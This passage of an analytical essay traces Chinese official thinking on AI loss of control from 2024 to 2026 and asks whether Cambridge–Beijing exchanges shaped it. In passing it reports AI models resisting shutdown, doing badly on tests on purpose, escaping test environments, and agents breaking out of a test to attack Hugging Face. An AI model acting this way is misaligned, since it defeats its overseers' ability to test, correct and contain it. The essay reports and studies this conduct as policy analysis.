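A safety framework released two months later, in September 2024, was much less ambiguous. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, says the framework came out under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Its drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control. Reuters calls this the first explicit scenario of that kind in Chinese policy. In 2019 Zeng's group had mentioned superintelligence without saying what the "potential risks" were. The dangers described in the 2024 framework were roughly those that existential-risk researchers had been describing for years.

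### Loss of control in official texts, 2025–2026

The Politburo, the Party's top group of about two dozen leaders, held a study session on AI in April 2025, only its second on the subject. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and proposed systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues took this as a sign that regulation might follow.

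The internet regulator issued a new version of its framework that September. The drafters now thought that AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then gather resources and seek power. They added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

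A third version followed in September 2026. MIRI quotes it in a memo on encouraging signals from China, updated in October. TC260, the national standards committee that drafted it, wrote that AI already showed a trend towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems make better AI systems, and that its development "may exceed human anticipation and control". The committee listed disobedience and deception among the risks of AI models. The first version was about a possible future, but the committee now also discussed industry reports of models that had resisted being switched off, deliberately done badly on tests or broken out of their test environments.

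These frameworks are guidance. The government came closer to practical rules in May 2026, when the internet regulator and other bodies issued guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside problems like poisoned training data. The term probably refers more often to ordinary errors, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, than to an AI taking over the world, but a company that can reliably stop such errors is a little better prepared to stop a takeover. China still had no general AI law, although a foreign ministry official said in August that the government was speeding up its research on one.

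Xi Jinping, China's leader, used the same language at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He called on people to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to make sure AI always stays under human control. His wording on human control is close to the wording Xue's committee used in 2021.

The strongest statement so far appeared in mid-November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports the journal's warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet that authoritative. Some readers thought it might be the journal's own view and not a change of policy. A few days later Xi met President Trump,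 who said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of the meeting gave little further detail.

### Caution and growth in the same speeches

MIRI compiled its memo to show that China wants to coordinate on AI risk and did not look for contrary statements, which are easy to find, often in the same speech or month.

| Occasion | Caution | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo session, April 2025 | "unprecedented risks and challenges" | Xi: "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" |
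| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | Forestall loss of control | AI is a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily |
| Commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, July 2026 | Loss of control is a real risk | Never refuse to develop or use AI |
| Response to American warnings, September 2026 | The security minister listed six main risks | Beijing rejected calls to slow down |

The comparison with a horse comes from the Shanghai speech by Xi that MIRI quotes on loss of control. Two days after the speech, a commentator on *Qiushi*'s website explained that steadiness without speed is stagnation and speed without steadiness is reckless. The commentator gave biased algorithms, information bubbles and misuse of data as examples of the dangers. The explanation did not mention losing control of AI, which Xi had also talked about.

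Another commentary on the same website took the danger more seriously. It discussed the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The writer, Zhong Yan, retold Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that covers the earth in paperclips because nobody gave it any other goal. Zhong also quoted the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of a complete loss of control at 10% to 20%. Zhong concluded that governance should speed up while development continued, and criticised the European Union for regulating so strictly that it held back innovation.

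In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the risks of AI. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that one of the six main risks he listed was a threat to the security of China's political regime. According to the Reuters report, Chen also worried that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. A Straits Times columnist thought Beijing's more immediate fear was that people would use AI to tear society apart (*AI Armageddon looks different from China*, 2026). CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says Chinese policymakers see AI as powerful but governable.

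Chinese officials take loss of control over AI seriously enough to plan for it, but it has not displaced their older worries or their wish for growth. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, calls for wider use of AI across the economy. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research body, wrote in its January 2026 report on AI safety governance that industry needs a "safety core" inside its "development flywheel", treating safety as a condition for AI's continued spread.

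Some in the Party press reject the premise behind the long-term planning clause. In June 2026 Yang Jianlei argued in *Hongqi Wengao*, a periodical that appears on *Qiushi*'s website, that AI is a tool of production, not a "digital life" or another mind. Yang thought panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic mistakes. Zeng strongly disagrees with Yang's view of AI and believes that AGI and superintelligence would be alive.

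In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) argues that the state is also pursuing AGI. If so, officials are warning about a technology they are trying to build, as Zeng did in 2019. Johnson's best evidence is local. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two ministries backed a new institute for general AI, and in 2023 the city promised to explore "new paths toward AGI", including brain-inspired systems, Zeng's field. In April 2025 Shanghai announced an AGI programme that also included brain-inspired intelligence.

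The case is weaker for the central government. Johnson treats the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 as making AGI a national goal, but the passages quoted from it are about AI agents, foundation models and their use in industry. The Chinese word *tongyong* can mean either "general" or "general-purpose", so a ministry that orders factories to adopt *tongyong* models may want them to use something like a chatbot. Johnson does show that China is not indifferent to AGI, but most central policy is compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that China mainly wants AI for economic development.

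Zeng now goes further than either the clause or the government. In the interview that China Daily excerpted in February 2026, he said it would be better to slow down slightly and make AI safe than to rush and lead humanity into irreversible danger. In the Chinese text in People's Daily (2026), he also said that today's main method of training AI to follow human values, which relies on people's feedback, will very likely fail with superintelligence. He wanted an international body with the power to enforce rules, and said that advanced, developed countries had a particular duty to prevent a blind rush.

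The Party's main newspaper printed this, which shows that a Chinese scientist is allowed to call for slower development in public. That fits less well with the response to American calls for a slowdown seven months later. One possible explanation is that Zeng's interviewer had accused "some developed countries" of pressing the accelerator to the floor, so readers could take Zeng's advice as meant mostly for foreigners.

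### Zeng's Beijing institute and CnAISDA

Zeng was involved in two organisations that appeared in the mid-2020s and might look like a late response to the clause's call for research.

Zeng directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which gives him a platform with official associations. Singer and colleagues compare it to a national AI safety institute, but at the municipal level, and think it evaluates the safety of Chinese models. In July 2026, Guancha's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) introduced him as its director and as a professor at Renmin University, without mentioning CASIA. The article reported his remarks at the World Peace Forum in Beijing, where he said there had always been a risk that AI would replace people and cause their extinction, and that people must not forget their responsibility to control it.

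The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the national body, launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI Action Summit. Fu Ying, the former deputy foreign minister, presented it there as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Zeng had been working towards something similar. In June 2024 he announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network", and that September he showed a slide at the United Nations with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. He must have known about the plans by then, and may have helped to make them.

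Several groups had wanted to serve as China's AI safety institute. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the American think tank IAPS, highlighted five organisations that already did some of the work of a safety institute, including BAAI, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Singer and colleagues describe rival bids in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute before one existed. The government brought existing organisations together instead of choosing one of them.

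DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* lists the institute's members, which include BAAI, CASIA, Peking University and Tsinghua University, all of which released or endorsed the Beijing AI Principles in 2019. A less obvious member is a centre under the industry ministry that helps run trade associations and has a military-industrial arm. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent development.

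Tsinghua is central to the network. It provides the address and telephone number, and Fu, Xue and the computer scientist Andrew Yao all work there. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* lists Zeng among CnAISDA's leaders too, but he was one member of a group that had better connections to the government than he did. Yao has received a public letter of praise from Xi, and Xue advises the State Council.

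CnAISDA was more explicit than the 2019 clause about what could go wrong. In a document for the Paris launch, its members proposed "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Chinese version also refers to existential risks but includes only early warnings, without thresholds. The difference is substantial because a developer with a threshold would know in advance when to act. CnAISDA's name also puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese, which Singer and colleagues read as a way of appealing to two audiences.

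In June 2025 they found little sign that CnAISDA did any work inside China. They could identify no dedicated staff, research team or budget, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Some of CnAISDA's members tested models for output that might damage China's image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals, but they had done so before joining. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* called CnAISDA a loose network without a secretariat and suggested that the government might not have decided what to do about AI safety.

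Singer and colleagues concluded that it mainly served to represent China abroad. They thought the government probably backed it mostly to gain a place in international discussions, although the scientists involved were sincerely worried about catastrophe. They thought the April 2025 Politburo session might show the group's influence on Xi. This is possible, since the session took place two months after the launch, but the leadership had already set its goal on AI safety in July 2024.

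They proposed the World AI Conference of July 2025 as an early test of how seriously the leadership took the subject. Premier Li Qiang called there for a global AI governance framework with broad consensus, but this required nothing of Chinese companies. The framework that September, which included a principle on loss of control, was better evidence that the leadership took the subject seriously. The most promising step on testing came from industry, when seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by an alliance under the industry ministry's guidance.

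### Did the clause cause any of this?

The sequence from 2019 to 2026 is consistent with the long-term planning clause having succeeded, but it would look much the same if the clause had no effect.

The June 2019 principles are the best candidate for an effect on government policy, but it is hard to trace that effect to the Beijing AI Principles because Zeng helped to write both texts. He had recommended planning for AGI in print six months earlier. Even if BAAI had never released any principles, he would still have sat on the national committee with the same opinions and could have proposed the same sentence. The similarity is good evidence that his views, or those of a small circle, reached a government text, but poor evidence that they needed the Beijing AI Principles to get there. The Beijing principles might have helped by showing the committee that BAAI and leading universities would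 accept such language, but nobody on the committee is known to have said so.

Later texts have less in common with the clause. Almost anyone worried about AI might use the phrase "always under human control", and in 2019 Fu had led work on a separate set of principles that also included making AI safe and controllable. Even more distinctive shared wording can be misleading. Zeng often writes of symbiosis between humans and machines, and the State Council used similar language in its AI+ plan, but Zeng meant living beside other minds, while the State Council was describing the use of AI agents in public administration.

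Zeng and Xue served on the committee in its early years and, along with four of the institutions behind the Beijing AI Principles, helped to build CnAISDA in 2025. This overlap is roughly what one would expect anyway, because China has a limited number of leading AI institutes and well-connected experts on AI ethics. Any national body would probably include several of them, whatever they had signed in 2019.

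Other developments are stronger candidates for a cause. In a Carnegie Endowment (2024) article, Sheehan dated the big change in Chinese thinking on AI safety to the previous two years, which would put it at least three years after the clause. AI itself had improved enormously by then. Singer and colleagues give much of the credit to international statements by scientists and to the 2023 British summit at Bletchley Park, after which Chinese experts wanted an institute like those in Britain and the United States. In 2026, Zhong tried to persuade *Qiushi*'s readers that the danger was real by citing an attack by OpenAI's agents and the opinions of Bostrom, Hinton and Elon Musk. Zhong did not cite the 2019 clause, although a Chinese source would have suited a Party website at least as well.

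No early draft, committee member's recollection or official text citing the clause is known, and any of these would be much better evidence than similar wording. Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews, but their account of how CnAISDA came about mentions neither the Beijing AI Principles nor the Cambridge partnership. Their profile of Zeng covers his work for the United Nations, the national committee and Beijing-AISI, but not the principles he drafted. MIRI was looking for encouraging signs and quotes Zeng at length, but it also leaves out the principles.

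## Did these contacts lead to later international work on AI safety?

The last known Cambridge–Beijing workshop took place in December 2022, a few months before governments became interested in the risk of human extinction from AI. Zeng took part in many of the international efforts that followed, and Ó hÉigeartaigh joined several. It is hard to tell whether the partnership led to their involvement, because both men had other contacts who could have invited them.

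### Zeng at the United Nations

In March 2023 Zeng signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In May he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng's Cambridge contacts are not needed to explain either signature. He had spoken at the Future of Life Institute's conference more than three months before he announced the partnership that became ChinUK.

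The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023. Britain, which held the presidency that month, called the meeting. Zeng and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic were the two outside experts who briefed the Council. Singer and colleagues report that Zeng warned that advanced AI might cause human extinction. News reports introduced him as co-director of ChinUK.

The Security Council briefing is the best candidate for an effect of the Cambridge work. A British embassy official had attended ChinUK's launch, and the Chinese scientist at the briefing ran a centre jointly with a British university, which made him a natural choice for a meeting that Britain organised. But no known account explains how Britain chose him, and he would have been on most short lists anyway because he sat on China's national AI governance committee and spoke openly about AGI.

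In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed 38 experts to an advisory body on AI. Zeng was one of two Chinese members, according to *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China*, an article in The Diplomat by three Concordia AI staff members. He already had other ties to the UN system. A biography on a Singaporean government website lists him as an expert for UNESCO on AI ethics and for the World Health Organization on AI in health care.

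Zeng has continued to talk about superintelligence since then. In a November 2025 lecture, which Peking University's Yenching Academy summarised in *Zeng Yi*, he compared people facing a superintelligence to ants facing people, and asked whether anyone who feared being harmed by such an AI had ever thought of protecting ants. He also told students that present AI systems were already a substantial threat, and described what he called a true military case in which an AI tried to attack the officer who was stopping it. This example is weak evidence for his point because it closely resembles a story that an American air force colonel told in 2023 and then withdrew, explaining that it had been a thought experiment.

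Zeng's advice on governance in the same lecture was much closer to the 2020 paper. He thought global AI governance was at risk of failing, and that countries should agree on specific solutions, such as technical standards for privacy, instead of seeking a single system that suits everyone. He may have taken this view from his work with Cambridge, or brought it to the paper himself. He also argued that the UN was the only legitimate body that represented every country fairly, and that countries should store their own data at home. China's government also generally prefers to work through the UN, which may make it easier for him to warn about extinction without seeming to side with foreigners.

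Zeng also joined Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, in signing a declaration by The Elders, a group of former political leaders. The signatories wanted AI safety to cover social, political and economic effects, and called the UN's role indispensable. That is a broader idea of safety than most existential-risk researchers use, but it fits well with the Beijing AI Principles.

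### The invitation to Bletchley

The British government held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and its decision to invite China caused a row. Singer and colleagues write that the government invited China because it judged that China had to be there, and they mention no Cambridge role. Bringing about the invitation would probably have been the most important result of the Cambridge researchers' China work.

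Concordia AI has a better claim to have influenced the decision to invite China. Brian Tse told a Carnegie Council podcast that British experts and policymakers had debated in the summer of 2023 whether China should attend, and that his organisation had publicly argued for inviting it. Its main evidence was a report of more than 150 pages on AI safety in China, published on 23 October, nine days before the summit. That was probably too late to affect the invitation. Concordia AI's earlier arguments could have helped, but Tse did not claim that they changed the government's mind.

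China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. Concordia AI reports that Tse, Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also attended. China and 27 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union, acknowledging that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm.

Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, called it "tremendously heartening" that countries from Kenya to the United States and China had agreed. He did not say that he or his centre had played any part in the invitation. The centre had claimed credit for much smaller successes, so it would probably have mentioned a role in this one. Its researchers may have advised officials privately, but there is no known record of this.

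The comment does contain an idea from the 2020 paper. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped the next summit would help countries decide which standards had to be international and which "can be left to national discretion". A few months later, Tse and two colleagues asked almost the same question in The Diplomat, ending with the same six words. They may have read the comment or heard the phrase at one of the many meetings both organisations attended. So the idea seems to have spread among specialists, but that is much less than influencing a government.

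Ó hÉigeartaigh has continued to write about the AI race. He began before ChinUK, so the partnership can't be the source of this work, though years of talking to Chinese colleagues probably made it better informed. He and Huw Price also signed, as individuals, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for governments to agree on things that AI must never do.

### The International AI Safety Report

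After Bletchley, Britain asked Bengio to lead a scientific review of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Zeng served on the expert advisory panel for the 2025 edition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists him as an author, along with two Tsinghua professors: Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu.

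Countries and international organisations nominate the panel's members, according to Gates Cambridge's *Scholar contributes to international AI safety report*. China presumably nominated Zeng and would have had little reason to consult Cambridge about it. The Chinese role in writing the report also came from outside Cambridge, through Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, who was on the writing team for the 2025 edition.

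The known Cambridge contributor to the 2026 edition is Tiancheng Hu, a Gates scholar who was not part of the 2019 group. Ó hÉigeartaigh is not known to have helped write it.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest later equivalent to the Cambridge workshops is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists on extreme risks. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang convened the first in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. None of them had a post at ChinUK. The meeting's partners were the Ditchley Foundation, the research non-profit FAR AI and Russell's group at Berkeley, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

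The Ditchley signatories wrote that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity within decades. They wanted governments to register all models above a certain level of ability, including copies of openly published ones, and to require independent audits. They also called for red lines, and for the immediate shutdown of every copy of any system that crossed one. They said leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

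Unlike the long-term planning clause, the Ditchley statement identified who should act and included a figure that outsiders could check. It was published in English and Chinese, and the Chinese text uses *shengcunxing fengxian*, a term for existential risk. Zeng signed the statement, so he had clearly endorsed the idea by 2023, whatever he meant by "existential" when Tse quoted him in 2019.

Three more meetings had taken place by the summer of 2025. The table uses the signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

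| Meeting | Main subject | Signatories from organisations in China | Zeng signed | Ó hÉigeartaigh signed |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Registration, audits and spending on safety | 4 | Yes | No |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines for developing AI | 13 | Yes | No |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a global public good | About 12 | Yes | No |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives its makers | 15 | No | Yes |

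In Beijing the scientists proposed banning AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Three of the Chinese signatories came from BAAI, including Huang Tiejun, who had been in Puerto Rico in 2019. Others included Fu Ying, Xue Lan, the head of Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The next day the group presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials. The officials were enthusiastic, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, though the organisers had an interest in describing the meeting that way.

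In Venice the signatories called for international arrangements to deal with AI emergencies and for research on ways to verify safety claims. The Berggruen Institute hosted them, and its China Center director, Bing Song, was a fellow of ChinUK. Song's fellowship suggests a link to the Cambridge work, though the institute had its own interest in China and had made Zeng a fellow before ChinUK existed.

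By the Shanghai meeting, the scientists were more worried about existing systems. They wrote that some AI systems already showed an ability and tendency to undermine their makers' efforts to control them. They wanted developers to test models before and after release, and an international body to help check that nobody crossed the red lines. The Chinese signatories included Tse and two people from CAICT, the government research body.

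The fifth and latest dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, organised it with an Oxford University group. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Yao and Zhang signed again. The main subject this time was misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists. The signatories expected groups with very little capacity to gain some of a state's cyberattack abilities within a year. They wanted a legal agreement, stronger than voluntary promises, requiring developers to test the most capable models and delay their release if necessary. They thought the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

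That is a promising subject for rivals, because neither government wants terrorists to be able to shut down its hospitals. It also fits the 2020 paper's suggestion to start with outcomes to avoid, but four computer scientists could easily have reached the same approach without reading the paper.

The signatory lists are a rough test of ChinUK's influence. Of the 15 people on its staff list, only Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh signed any of the first four statements, and never the same one. If the partnership had been an important source of invitations, more of its staff should have signed, or at least these two should have signed the same statement. Zeng also had a simpler route to an invitation. He had already met Bengio in Puerto Rico, and Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, was another of the Ditchley signatories.

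Ó hÉigeartaigh's comparison with the Pugwash conferences fits the dialogues better than it fits ChinUK, because participants in the dialogues have taken their conclusions directly to officials. The group in Beijing also drew this parallel, writing that cooperation between scientists and governments had helped avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War.

### Other routes between China and the West

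Chinese and Western researchers had many ways to meet without Cambridge. Concordia AI was probably the most persistent intermediary. Tse thought Chinese specialists followed European AI law and OpenAI's safety research every day, while foreigners often knew little about Chinese work. The 2020 paper had described the same gap. Concordia AI tried to close it by publishing reports in English, and also worked inside China. In July 2025, it and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI, with warning signs and red lines for dangers such as self-replication and strategic deception.

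That same month, Concordia AI held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination. Its *Special Edition* lists the Carnegie Endowment, two Tsinghua institutes and two Oxford groups among the co-hosts. Tse had recommended such workshops before ChinUK existed, so the idea need not have come from Cambridge.

BAAI's annual conference was another meeting place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the audience in 2023 that making advanced AI safe would need the best minds from around the world. In 2024, Tegmark's comments on a panel there prompted several Chinese participants to say they liked the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues describe this as the first sign that China might set one up.

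Tsinghua had the best political connections. Its talks with the Brookings Institution covered military questions that ChinUK mostly avoided. In April 2026 Xue Lan spoke alongside Tegmark on Capitol Hill, at a public meeting on existential risk from AI that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired (Tsinghua University, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill*, 2026). No Chinese scholar is known to have spoken to American legislators at an event in the Cambridge–Beijing series.

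Some of the people who reached China's leaders belonged to none of these groups. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University with no known connection to ChinUK, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later he warned a Shanghai conference that AI in charge of its own training could go beyond what people can predict and control. Concordia AI noted that he had not previously spoken in public about the safety of the most advanced AI. It is not known whether he gave the Politburo the same warning. Geoffrey Hinton also met a Politburo member in July 2025, on what seems to have been his first visit to China.

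Governments have also started to talk directly. In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that American and Chinese negotiators proposed a system in September 2026 for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi then discussed AI with President Trump during a three-day visit to the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #82*). Officials probably didn't need a workshop on trust to see why a warning system might be useful, because Hugging Face had been attacked that July.

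### What would have happened without the Cambridge work?

Most of the later events would have changed little if Cambridge had never worked with Zeng.

| Later event | Link to the Cambridge–Beijing work | Probable result without it |
|---|---|---|
| World Internet Conference reports, 2025–2026 | Documented: Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the programme together | Similar reports with another foreign co-leader |
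| Launch of AIR Net, 2025 | Documented: the two men chaired it together | A launch with another co-chair |
| Security Council briefing, 2023 | Zeng's ChinUK title, but no record of why Britain chose him | The same meeting, possibly with another Chinese expert |
| UN advisory body and International AI Safety Report | Zeng took part | Probably no change |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh took part, at different meetings | Nearly the same meetings and statements |
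| China's invitation to Bletchley | None known | Probably no change |
| Tsinghua–Brookings talks | None known | No change |
| US–China government talks, 2026 | None known | No change |

AIR Net, the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance, is the most direct continuation after the World Internet Conference reports. According to Beijing Normal University, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh chaired its inauguration at a conference of the Alliance of International Science Organizations and issued a joint statement. They were backing a new project together six years after the first Cambridge workshop, so their relationship had outlasted ChinUK, though ChinUK's history shows that launching a project is only a small achievement.

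Yao, Zhang, Xue and Fu, unlike Zeng, had no post at ChinUK, yet each has had at least as large a part in the dialogues as he has. Evidently, a Chinese expert with a strong reputation and good English could reach these forums without help from Cambridge. Zeng might have needed more help than they did, since he had neither Yao's scientific fame nor Fu's diplomatic career. But by the summer of 2019, when the partnership had barely started, he had already been to Puerto Rico and joined the national committee.

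Early contacts may have had more effect than each event suggests on its own, because someone who speaks well at one meeting gets invited to the next. By 2023 Zeng had spent several years discussing AI ethics with foreigners in English. Cambridge gave him some of that practice and a British title that journalists recognised. If the title helped get him to the Security Council in July 2023, it could also have helped with the UN advisory body that October. None of the people who chose him for either role is known to have said that it did.
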